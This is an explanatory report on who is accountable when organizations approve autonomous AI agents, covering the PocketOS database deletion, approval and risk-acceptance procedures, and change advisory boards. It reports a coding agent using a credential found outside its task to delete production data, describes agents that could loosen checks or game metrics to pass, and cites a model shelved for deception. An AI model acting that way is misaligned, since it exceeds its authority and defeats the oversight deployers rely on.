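# Who is accountable when an organization signs off on deploying an autonomous agent

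## Who is involved when an agent is deployed, and what accountability means

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, without a person choosing each step. Before an organization deploys an agent, someone with authority usually approves it. The recorded approval is called a sign-off, and the person named on it is the approver. Many sign-offs include a risk acceptance, a written decision to deploy the agent despite the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place.

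If an agent causes harm, the question of who is accountable can have more than one correct answer, because several companies have usually contributed to the harm and "accountable" has at least four meanings. An incident at a small software company in April 2026 shows both difficulties.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live store of its customers' records. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026).

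According to Crane, the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing, when its login details did not work. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this, it used an access token, which works as a password for software, that it had found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete storage. A single request deleted the volume that held the production database and the backups Railway kept with it. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's programming interface (API) did not require confirmation.

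The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Railway was able to recover the data. Crane and Railway both confirmed the recovery, according to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said it took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab, 2026), explains that the company keeps a second set of backups off-site for disasters, and that the deletion had only made the backups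 look unavailable on the customer's screen. PocketOS's customers therefore lost a Saturday of normal business but, as far as anyone has reported, no data permanently. Part of that lost business was due to the time Railway took to establish what data it still had.

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had used an old route into Railway's systems. Deletions made that way took effect immediately, while deletions from Railway's dashboard were delayed for 48 hours and customers could undo them. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware, which reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), had seen no statement from either company.

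Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's powers. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or one project, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope on offer. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. If Abdelwahab is right, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by choosing a narrower token, though Railway had done little to point Crane towards one.

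### The parties and what each could have prevented

Six kinds of party are involved in a case like this: the model developer, the agent's vendor, the cloud provider, the deployer, the user and the injured third party. Lawyers use a similar division. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026) sets out how English law applies to harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it on behalf of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on law and new technology. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026), a summary of that statement by a member of its expert group, lists the parties as data providers, foundation model developers, application developers, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. PocketOS and the employee using the agent would both seem to count as users in that list. It helps to distinguish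 them, because an organization decides whether to have an agent at all and an employee usually does not.

Anthropic, the model developer, trained the model and so influenced how readily it takes drastic steps that nobody requested. A developer can learn about such tendencies in general through testing, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that Anthropic knew about PocketOS, its token or its storage. Better training might have made the deletion less likely, but Anthropic could not have narrowed the token's permissions or moved the backups. Crane left the model's share of responsibility for a later post.

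The vendor is Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, which wrote the model's standing instructions and built the controls through which it runs commands. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes guardrails that can stop commands that would destroy a production environment. He also alleges that the company had warning of failures, and cites a Cursor employee who acknowledged in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in a mode that should have kept agents from making changes. A vendor can make its tool wait for a person's approval before running any command that deletes data. Written instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. Crane says that the agent broke one, but the rule he quotes prohibits destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code. Read literally, it did not cover a request to delete cloud storage.

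Railway knew the most about how the loss could happen. It had built one route that deleted volumes immediately and another that waited two days, and its documentation stated that wiping a volume also deletes the backups on it. Crane says customers had been asking for narrower tokens for years. Railway could have prevented the incident with the change it made days later. But it could not tell that this request came from an agent acting on a mistaken guess. Abdelwahab explains that the API treated the request like any other with a valid token, whether from a person or a script.

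PocketOS was the deployer, the organization that put the agent to work in its own business. It knew which data its customers depended on. Crane says the company did not know what the token could do, and Railway's account of its token page makes that believable. Even without knowing this, PocketOS could have kept the token out of any file the agent could read and kept a recent copy of the database with another provider. A review of the credentials the agent could reach, done before deployment, would have had a fair chance of finding the token. Crane does not mention one. In a company of that size, the approver might well have been Crane, who had also created the token.

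The user is the person who gave the agent its task, and Crane does not say who that was. This person knew what the agent was supposed to do and had no reason to expect a deletion. When an action takes nine seconds, a user can intervene only if the tool shows the command and waits for an answer.

The third parties harmed were the rental businesses and the people who had booked cars. They did not know that an agent, a token or a shared volume existed. At most, a rental business could have kept its own copy of its bookings.

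Each party thus had part of the relevant knowledge. Anthropic and Anysphere knew the agent, Railway knew what the token and the deletion route could do, and PocketOS knew what was on the volume. Outsiders find the parties hard to tell apart. Leib's report wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, names Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers and PocketOS as both a deployer and a victim. It does not name Railway the company in any of these roles, but lists Railway's API and storage volumes among the systems involved.

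### Four meanings of "accountable"

In everyday use a person may be accountable for an agent in any of these senses:

- **Having the task.** It is this person's job to see that the agent works safely.
- **Owing an explanation.** Someone is entitled to ask this person what happened and why.
- **Owing compensation.** The law requires this person or company to pay for the harm. The legal term is liability, which also covers penalties.
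- **Being blamed.** Other people consider the harm this person's fault.

Scholars of government have given the fullest account of the duty to explain. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. Consequences can be formal, such as a fine or disciplinary measure, or informal, such as damage to a reputation. For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not be imposed, and without that possibility the actor is only supplying information.

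Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, but the definition also applies to companies. Suppose a head of engineering signs a form that allows a coding agent to work on machines that hold cloud credentials. The head is the actor, and the forum might be the chief executive, the board, a regulator or a customer with a contractual right to audit. The head is accountable in Bovens's sense if one of these can summon the head, ask why the form did not mention the credentials, and then withdraw the head's authority to approve agents. If nobody has the standing to ask about the form, the head is not accountable, even though the company has a record of the approval. Bovens likewise distinguishes transparency from accountability, because open files help a forum do its work but do not create a forum.

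Bovens's definition also separates approval from accountability. Approval is a form of control exercised before the agent starts, while accountability comes after the event, although people who expect to have to explain themselves may act differently beforehand. His later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality for which we praise an official or an organization, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which a forum can call an actor to account. A company that says it is "accountable for its AI" is claiming the virtue. An outsider can test the mechanism by asking who can question whom and what consequences can follow.

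When a forum investigates a large organization, it can hardly tell who did what because so many people contributed to a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands and describes four ways to choose who answers. The forum can treat the organization itself as the actor, as courts often do, and avoid sorting out individual roles. It can start with the person at the top, who answers for everyone below and can then question them. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens considers fair only in special cases such as small bodies that decide together. Or it can judge each individual by what they actually contributed, which he considers the most defensible morally. A senior approver answers for the agent because of rank under the top-down approach, while under the individual approach the forum has to ask what the approver knew, what the approver could have found out,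 and what others left off the form.

In the PocketOS case, who was accountable depends on which of the four meanings is used. PocketOS had the task of keeping the rental firms' records safe, because those firms had subscribed to its service. Railway gave the fullest explanation of the deletion. Its accountability was informal. No court had ordered it to explain, but its customers could question it in public and leave if they disliked the answer, and Crane was urging them to consider leaving.

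Compensation is decided differently. Whittaker reports that under English law, contracts will generally decide who bears a loss within an AI supply chain. The rental firms had contracts with PocketOS, so they would naturally bring any claim for a lost Saturday against PocketOS first, even if Railway's deletion route contributed more to the loss. PocketOS could then try to recover the money from Railway or Anysphere, as far as its contracts with them allow. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers. A deployer can also owe compensation without a contract, under rules that a later section explains.

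Blame spread furthest, with Crane blaming Cursor and Railway, and Cooper's statement listing the "rogue customer AI" first. *Empty Pockets*, a commentary on the programming site The Daily WTF, faulted Railway for its all-powerful tokens and PocketOS for leaving one in a file. One reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum opened on Railway's forum, blamed the founder's stray key and added that keys with narrower permissions would be welcome. Blame can also fall on someone who had little control over an automated system, a pattern the researcher Madeleine Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

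### Why the agent cannot be accountable in law

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this reply a confession. It has some use as evidence, because Crane could compare the rules it listed with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. It is weaker evidence of why the agent acted, since the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question. It also falls short of accountability on Bovens's definition, because the agent could not face consequences. PocketOS could stop using it, but the agent had no job, money or reputation to lose.

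The law reaches the same result through legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but under English law an AI system is not. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* identifies this as the starting point of the Taskforce's analysis. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, also on the draft, concludes that responsibility must therefore rest with a human or another legal person. The Taskforce's statement is not law, though Whittaker notes that courts have often cited its earlier statements on digital assets.

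An agent has no assets because it is not a legal person. It may operate a bank account and move large sums, but the money belongs to whoever holds the account. If a court ordered the agent to pay, it could seize nothing from the agent itself. The injured party therefore needs a defendant who can be legally liable and has money to pay.

Legal scholars disagree about how much this leaves uncovered. *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* describes the conventional worry that developers and operators can say the system acted autonomously, and because the system cannot be liable, the victim has no one to hold liable. The paper argues that courts could sensibly apply existing doctrines if they looked more closely at the people and companies around the system. The Taskforce takes a similar view of English law. Its statement concludes that victims have remedies even without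 a special AI statute, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The PocketOS case gives that view some support. The agent acted without instructions, but the published accounts identify several human choices that made the deletion possible, including how the token was stored and how the deletion route was designed.

Parliament could change the agent's legal status. HSF Kramer notes that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has raised the possibility of legal personality for some AI systems in a discussion paper. An injured rental firm could then sue the agent itself, but it would have nothing to collect unless the change also required someone to provide the agent with funds or insurance.

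## How an organization approves an agent and accepts the risk in writing

Because the law cannot hold an agent liable, an organization has to decide in advance who may deploy it and how much risk that person may accept. Written procedures in government and business tend to follow the same order. Someone proposes a use, someone else assesses what could go wrong, and the team adds safeguards. A person with authority then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, on what conditions and until what date.

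### The steps of an approval

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to issue refunds. The proposal should state which requests the agent will handle, which will stay with staff, and why the job needs an agent at all. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ordinary software with fixed rules serves some uses better. If the retailer refunds every unopened item returned within 30 days, it does not need an agent for those returns.

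The organization next assesses the agent's risk, which IMDA treats as a combination of how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. The harm depends on what data the agent can see, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Failure is more likely when the agent chooses its own steps, the task is complicated, or the agent reads outside material, which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. A refund agent has several of these risks because it moves money and reads messages from strangers, and the retailer will struggle to recover a mistaken refund.

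One of IMDA's case studies shows how an assessment can determine what an agent may do. Dayos, a company that sells agents for business software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer checks a sample of the automated tickets.

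The automated group also includes requests for access to systems, which Dayos classes as fully reversible. If the agent gave the wrong person access to payroll, Dayos could withdraw the access two weeks later, but that person might already have read everyone's salary. An assessor should ask whether the company can undo the consequences as well as the action.

The team then chooses safeguards. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software over instructions to the model. The retailer could instruct its agent never to refund more than $150, or it could set the payment system to reject any larger refund. The payment system would still reject a larger refund if a customer persuaded the agent to ignore its instructions.

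With the safeguards in place, the assessor tests the agent again and describes what can still go wrong. IMDA notes that some risk always remains, and the organization has to judge whether it is tolerable. The decider can approve the agent, approve it with conditions, send the proposal back, or refuse. Some companies put the proposal before a review board first (see the next section).

An approval also needs an expiry date because the evidence behind it goes out of date. The vendor may update the model, customers may find new ways to trick the agent, and staff may connect it to systems that nobody assessed.

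### Why the assessor does not decide

The assessor looks for faults in the agent, and the decider weighs them against the benefits. A manager who has promised the agent by January will be tempted to test it too lightly. An assessor who also decides will be tempted to be too cautious, because assessors get the blame when an agent fails and little credit when it works. Keeping the roles separate lets the assessor report bad news without having to cancel the project.

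The US government has written this separation into its procedure for approving computer systems, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-37, 2018). NIST defines an impartial assessor as one with no real or apparent conflict of interest over the system's development or operation, or over the judgment of whether its safeguards work. The system's owner can add explanations and rebuttals to the assessor's report but cannot change the findings. If the owner fixes a fault, the assessor tests again and adds the new result but keeps the original in the report, so the decider can see what the owner fixed and when.

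The assessor's independence has limits. NIST allows self-assessment and lets the official who will make the decision decide how independent the assessor must be. That official must follow the law and agency policy and consult others, including the inspector general's office, but an official in a hurry still has some room to choose a lenient assessor.

DeBardeleben (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the same separation should apply to the agent, so the process that proposes an action should not be its only approver and auditor. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could loosen the error tolerance or drop a diagnostic check, which would let the job finish but remove the evidence of a real problem.

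Similarly, if a retailer measures a refund agent by how many complaints it closes, the agent could score well by refunding everyone who complains. The assessor therefore needs a measure that the agent cannot satisfy by doing the job badly, such as whether its decisions follow the refund policy.

### Permission to use an agent and permission to reach a system

After approving an agent, an organization still has to decide what it may reach. A manager at PocketOS could reasonably have approved Cursor for programming work without learning of the stray token. The person who runs a system usually knows best what someone could do to it, and so should decide what the agent may do there. At the retailer, the payments manager might let the agent send refunds to the card a customer used, but not change card details. The manager of customer data might let it read orders but not export them.

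The two permissions also change at different times. Staff can connect an approved agent to a new system in minutes, long before anyone reviews the original approval. If each system needs its own permission, someone has a reason to ask questions about the new connection.

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that a central register record every agent's permissions. Those permissions should be narrow, limited in time and impossible to pass on. As a rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. That rule would have done little to protect PocketOS, because the token belonged to the founder.

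IMDA concedes that current access systems don't suit agents well. Many are designed for fixed permissions and a single user, but one agent may act for several people with different rights, or start other agents.

The drug company MSD separates the two decisions for agents that come inside a vendor's software. By default, such an agent may act only within that vendor's product. The vendor has presumably tested it there, but may not have tested how it acts on another company's platform. MSD also bases the amount of review on the agent's independence, which it rates on a five-level scale. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those above go to the company's technical architects and are tested where appropriate.

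### The US authorization to operate

An authorization to operate is a senior official's decision that a federal information system may run despite its remaining risk. It is the most developed model of a sign-off, although NIST wrote the current version in 2018, before companies used agents like Cursor. NIST's glossary describes the *authorizing official*, who makes this decision, as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk.

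The authorizing official receives a package with four main parts:

- an executive summary;
- the security and privacy plans, which describe the safeguards;
- the assessment reports, which record how well the safeguards work;
- a plan of action and milestones, which lists the faults the owner still has to fix, with resources and dates.

If the system handles personal information, the agency's senior privacy official reviews the package first. The authorizing official can ask for more information, and then decides for each risk whether to require a fix or accept it. An accepted fault stays in the assessment report and the agency keeps monitoring it, but it needs no entry in the plan of action, so nobody has a deadline for fixing it. A later review may be the first time anyone has to justify leaving it unfixed.

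NIST gives the official four possible decisions. An authorization to operate lets the system run. A common control authorization approves safeguards that several systems share, such as the locks and guards at a data center. An authorization to use lets an agency rely on another organization's authorization package for a shared or cloud system. A denial keeps the system off, or stops it if it is already running. The official can also withdraw an authorization, for example if the owner breaks its conditions.

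The authorization to use is the closest match for a company that buys an agent from a vendor. The buyer's official reads the provider's package, considers how old it is and how far the buyer's circumstances differ, and accepts the risk to the buyer's own information. In the federal system, this is possible only after another federal body has authorized the product. Most private buyers have no such body, but they can follow the same principle by using a vendor's test results to inform their own decision rather than replace it.

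A representative may do much of the authorizing official's work, including analyzing the risk, but NIST does not allow the official to delegate the decision to accept it. Several officials may accept the risk jointly, but the authorization then lasts only while they agree. If the authorizing official leaves, the successor has to review the file and, if satisfied, sign a new or updated decision. This prevents a common problem in companies, where the person named on an approval no longer works there.

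The written decision lists conditions, an end date and any events that force a review. For example, an official may limit the number of users or the hours of operation, require extra logging, or authorize the system only for long enough to complete a test.

After approval, the agency continuously monitors the system by assessing its safeguards and reporting to the official. The agency can replace the end date with an ongoing authorization if the system has passed a complete initial review and the monitoring is frequent and rigorous enough to support the official's decisions. Under an ongoing authorization, the official regularly reviews current information and decides again whether the risk is acceptable. NIST warns that automated tools may not supply enough information, in which case people have to fill the gaps.

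Some events require an immediate review regardless of the schedule. NIST's examples include a new threat, a change in the supply chain, a new authorizing official and a significant change to the system. A new or upgraded application can count as a significant change if it is likely to affect security or privacy. By that standard, an agent's owner should report a change to the underlying model, even if the product's name and interface stay the same. An agent can also start to behave differently because it is reading different material. This is harder to detect because nothing has been upgraded, so only monitoring the agent's behavior would reveal it.

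### Who signs under other rules

Singapore's framework is newer and deals specifically with agents. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it at Davos in January 2026, according to her ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). Companies do not have to follow it, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

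IMDA suggests that senior leaders set the permitted uses and the limits on data, product teams build and test the agent, and security teams set the minimum protections. But it leaves the decision on residual risk to "organisations" without saying which officer should make it, so a company could follow the advice and still have no named person responsible for accepting the risk.

One of the case studies suggests how to fill the gap. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, and each use has a "use case owner" who confirms that it is appropriate. A technology risk team advises on safeguards, and another team builds and monitors the system. Subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it, but the owner remains accountable for the decision to use the system.

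In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets further rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with legal, material or similar effects, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, document an impact assessment, monitor performance and give people meaningful opportunities to intervene, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains.

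The agency must safely stop a high-impact use that does not comply, unless its Chief AI Officer waives one or more of the requirements. The agency must make the waiver public, according to the law firm Wiley's analysis, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The Chief AI Officer is therefore accountable for the exception, and the authorizing official for running the system. An agent that decides benefit claims could need approval under both sets of rules.

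The officer who grants waivers also has a reason to want AI in use. The White House fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) calls Chief AI Officers "change agents and AI advocates" and tasks them with both promoting AI and reducing the risks of high-impact uses. Publishing a waiver is a useful check on that conflict because people outside the agency can read and question it. Private companies normally don't publish their risk acceptances.

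US bank supervisors faced a related problem with the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough influence to get it changed. The guidance made boards and senior managers responsible for how the bank managed model risk overall, and business units responsible for the risk of the models they used. Each bank's own policies set out who approved a particular model.

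That text defined a model as a method that produces quantitative estimates. A credit score fits the definition, but an agent that answers customers and moves money fits it only in part. A bank also has to use the version of the guidance in force when it approves the agent.

### A risk acceptance for a refund agent

The retailer's risk acceptance could fit on one page. The company, people and test results below are invented. Daggers (†) mark the lines that are usually vague in such documents.

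| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | The agent decides refund requests for online orders. Staff handle gift cards, suspected fraud and legal complaints. |
| Owner † | Maria Keller, head of customer service, owns the agent and accepts the risk. Nobody else may sign for her. |
| Assessor | Daniel Osei, internal audit, tested the agent on 1,000 past requests and reported on December 1, 2026. |
| Access † | The payments manager lets the agent send refunds to the original payment method. The data manager lets it read orders. It has no other access. |
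| Limits | $150 per refund, $300 per customer in 30 days, and $5,000 per day in total. The payment system enforces all three. |
| Residual risk † | In the test, the agent paid 12 refunds that the policy forbids and refused 20 that it allows. With 80 requests a day and an average refund of $50, wrong payments would cost about $4,300 in 90 days. If the agent failed completely on a Friday, the company could lose $15,000 before staff checked on Monday. |
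| Stopping the agent † | Any shift supervisor may cut off the agent's access to payments without asking first. |
| Expiry | March 7, 2027. The payment system rejects the agent's requests from that date. |
| Events that force a new review † | A new model or version; a new tool or connected system; a change in refund policy; a day on which the agent reaches the $5,000 limit; more than $500 in wrong refunds in a week; a new owner. |
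| Decision | Approved with the limits above on December 7, 2026. Signed, Maria Keller. |

Organizations often fill in these lines vaguely. The owner is "the customer service team", the agent has access to "relevant systems", and the residual risk is "low". Staff should "escalate concerns", and a new review follows "any significant change". People agree to these phrases easily because they commit nobody to anything. After an incident, nobody can tell from the form whether the agent went beyond what the approver accepted.

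The $4,300 estimate is based on past requests, so it assumes that customers will keep behaving as they did. They may not, particularly once some of them discover which stories persuade the agent. The $15,000 estimate is three days at the daily limit, so it holds even if the test was useless, as long as the payment system enforces the limit. Keller should have the authority to lose the full $15,000. If she can approve only $10,000 in spending, someone more senior should sign.

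The security chief of a large Japanese financial group told the consulting firm Deloitte that many organizations have never clearly defined how much cyber risk they will accept, or how to calculate it. An approver who has no agreed figure to compare an agent's risk with will probably write "low".

The wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because they cost the retailer nothing at first. At the rate in the test, the agent would turn away about 144 customers over 90 days who were entitled to their money. Keller can accept a loss on the company's behalf, but those customers haven't agreed to bear one. The form should include instructions for them on how to reach a person, and this one doesn't.

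Deloitte recommends that each significant use of AI have a business owner, a technical owner and someone who oversees the risk, with one of them accountable for the outcome. It also recommends deciding in advance who can approve, pause or restrict the system. Pausing the agent should require less seniority than approving it, because a supervisor who stops it by mistake delays some refunds, but having to find Keller on a Saturday before stopping it may lose the company another $5,000.

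### A refusal at OpenAI, and the new auditors

An approval procedure means little unless someone can refuse approval even when doing so hurts the business. Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

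Both faults matter to anyone who deploys an agent. If a model strays outside its authorized tasks, the deployer has to rely more on the limits in connected systems, and a model that deceives makes its own reports less useful for monitoring. OpenAI had a standard, a test result that fell short of it, and someone willing to act on the result. It later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

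The refusal also had limits. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, so outsiders had to rely largely on its account. OpenAI was deciding about a product as its developer, and did not assess any deployer's tokens, data or payment limits. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A retailer that moved its agent to that model would need a new review under the form above, however well OpenAI had tested it.

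Outside auditors could make decisions to approve an agent easier to check. On December 3, 2026, the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

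These deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. They apply to six large technology companies, not to the many businesses that deploy agents built on their models. A deployer may eventually be able to read the auditors' findings if the companies publish them, but it will still have to assess its own use of agents.

### How many organizations have such a process

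*State of AI in the enterprise*, a January 2026 Deloitte report, found that only 21% of organizations report mature governance of AI agents. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, also found that 80% of automation leaders plan to invest in agents faster. Organizations rated their own maturity, and the question did not ask specifically about sign-offs, so the 21% may include organizations without a written risk acceptance and leave out some that have one.

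Between December 2025 and February 2026, Deloitte separately surveyed 662 senior technology leaders at organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion. Only 11% named legal, compliance and risk departments as critical to achieving their objectives. A company would often draw an independent assessor from these departments. The survey did not cover companies the size of PocketOS, where the founder may be the owner, assessor and approver of the same agent.

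## What change advisory boards catch and what they miss

Many organizations already have a change advisory board (CAB), a group outside the delivery team that reviews proposed changes to live computer systems, such as an upgrade or a new connection to a payment service. The board could also review an agent before the approver signs. Boards are well placed to notice conflicts between changes, but the evidence that they stop faulty changes is weak. Agents make their work harder because an agent can change after the board has approved it.

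### How a board reviews a change

The change advisory board (CAB) comes from ITIL, a body of advice on running IT services that the British government began publishing in the 1980s. According to *The New Change Management*, an article from the research firm Forrester, the process exists to coordinate changes, reduce risk and leave an audit trail.

Regulation gave companies another reason to have a board. According to DORA, Google's research program on software delivery, many companies must separate duties, so that someone other than the author approves each change and nobody controls it from start to finish. Compliance managers also need evidence that somebody authorized every change, and a board's records provide it.

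Companies usually sort changes into three types. A standard change is routine and low-risk, and the company normally approves the procedure once, in advance. A normal change goes to the board. An emergency change, such as a repair during an outage, gets a faster review, often from a few board members. Under the Government of British Columbia's *Change Management* guidance, however, the board approves standard changes as well as normal ones.

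According to *How the CAB Process Works*, a manual for service-desk software, a board member opens a request, reads the business justification, the implementation plan and the supporting documents, and approves or rejects it. The next request then appears automatically. The member therefore judges the proposer's account of the change, and learns how the change behaves only if the proposer has attached test results.

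### What the studies found

DORA has surveyed thousands of developers since 2014, according to a talk published by IT Revolution. Its founders' 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, reports that organizations requiring outside approval, such as a board's, delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. External approval did not correlate with the share of changes that failed. In DORA's 2019 survey, organizations with a formal external approval process were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

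The 2.6 figure partly reflects how DORA measures performance. Two of its four main measures are delivery time and release frequency, and waiting for a board makes both worse even if the board does its job well. The wait can be long. A manager at Morgan Stanley says in the Team Topologies article that one engineer counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code.

The finding on failed changes bears more directly on safety, but it relies on people's assessments of their own organizations. Toby Weston, who worked on the DORA survey at Deutsche Bank, warns in the same article that experienced teams may rate themselves more harshly. Organizations with fragile or dangerous systems may also be more likely to set up boards. If so, equal failure rates could mean the boards were offsetting a higher underlying risk. A correlation cannot establish *Accelerate*'s conclusion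 that external approval is worse than no approval process.

DORA also suggests that boards could cause failures, because slow approval encourages teams to save up changes and release them together, and a large release has more ways to go wrong. DORA says its data support this. However, the 2018 analysis found no correlation between external approval and failure rate, so either the effect is small or boards also prevent some failures.

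The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analyzed over a million changes that a sample of firms had made to live systems in 2019, and 20,000 incidents that resulted from changes, for *Implementing Technology Change* (February 2021), according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021). The FCA also used questionnaires and workshops.

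HSF Kramer (2021) reports that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that in some firms the board had rejected no changes that year. The FCA questioned whether boards were an effective check and suggested that they might work more like flight control, presumably by scheduling changes so that they don't collide. Broader governance did seem to help. According to the FCA's own summary, firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes, and firms whose arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents.

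Major changes led to an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes, according to Out-Law's *New FCA report highlights technology change risk to consumers*. The rate was 1.5% for emergency changes, which can skip the usual checks, but this doesn't show that the checks are useless. The FCA suggested that staff may be more alert to risk in an emergency, or that the low rate may reflect an incident already being open. Staff might not log a second incident if the repair for the first goes wrong.

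The number of changes also limits what a board can do. According to King in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*, each firm made an average of 35,000 changes in 2019, or about 135 every working day. Out-Law's figures imply that around 55 a week at each firm were major. A single board that spent ten minutes on each major change would have to meet for about nine hours a week.

Forrester found that effective change management correlated with higher availability (the share of time systems are working), and this was among the strongest correlations in the study. Sending every change to a board, regardless of risk, did not correlate with higher availability, better business results or fewer failed changes. The link with availability is hard to interpret, because managers whose systems rarely fail are likely to call their change management effective. Forrester also points out that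 DORA compared central approval with approval inside the team, and did not test whether companies need a change process at all.

None of these studies assigned boards to some organizations and not others at random, so none can say how many failures a board prevents.

### How many failures a board can stop

Even a perfect board would approve almost every change, so an approval rate above 90% doesn't prove rubber-stamping. If about 4% of major changes cause incidents, a board that rejected only those would approve 96%. A board may also improve proposals without rejecting any. Engineers who expect questions may test more thoroughly, fix a weak plan after talking to a board member, or withdraw it before the meeting. These explanations could also account for a year with no rejections, but less easily. An auditor could check whether the board improves proposals by looking for ones that changed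 after a member asked about them.

The approval rate does not show how many of the rejected changes would have failed. Suppose engineers propose 100 changes and 5 of them would fail, a slightly higher rate than the FCA found for major changes. The board rejects 8 but cannot tell good changes from bad, so each change has an 8% chance of rejection. On average, the board stops 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 failures and blocks 7.6 changes that would have worked. Of the 92 changes that go ahead, 4.6 fail, which is still 5%. For each failure it stops, the board reviews 250 changes and rejects 19 sound ones.

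Now suppose automated tests flag 10 of the 100 changes, including 4 of the 5 that would fail. The board again rejects 8, choosing them at random from the flagged changes. It stops 3.2 failures on average, eight times as many as before. The improvement comes entirely from the tests, since the board's members are no better at judging changes.

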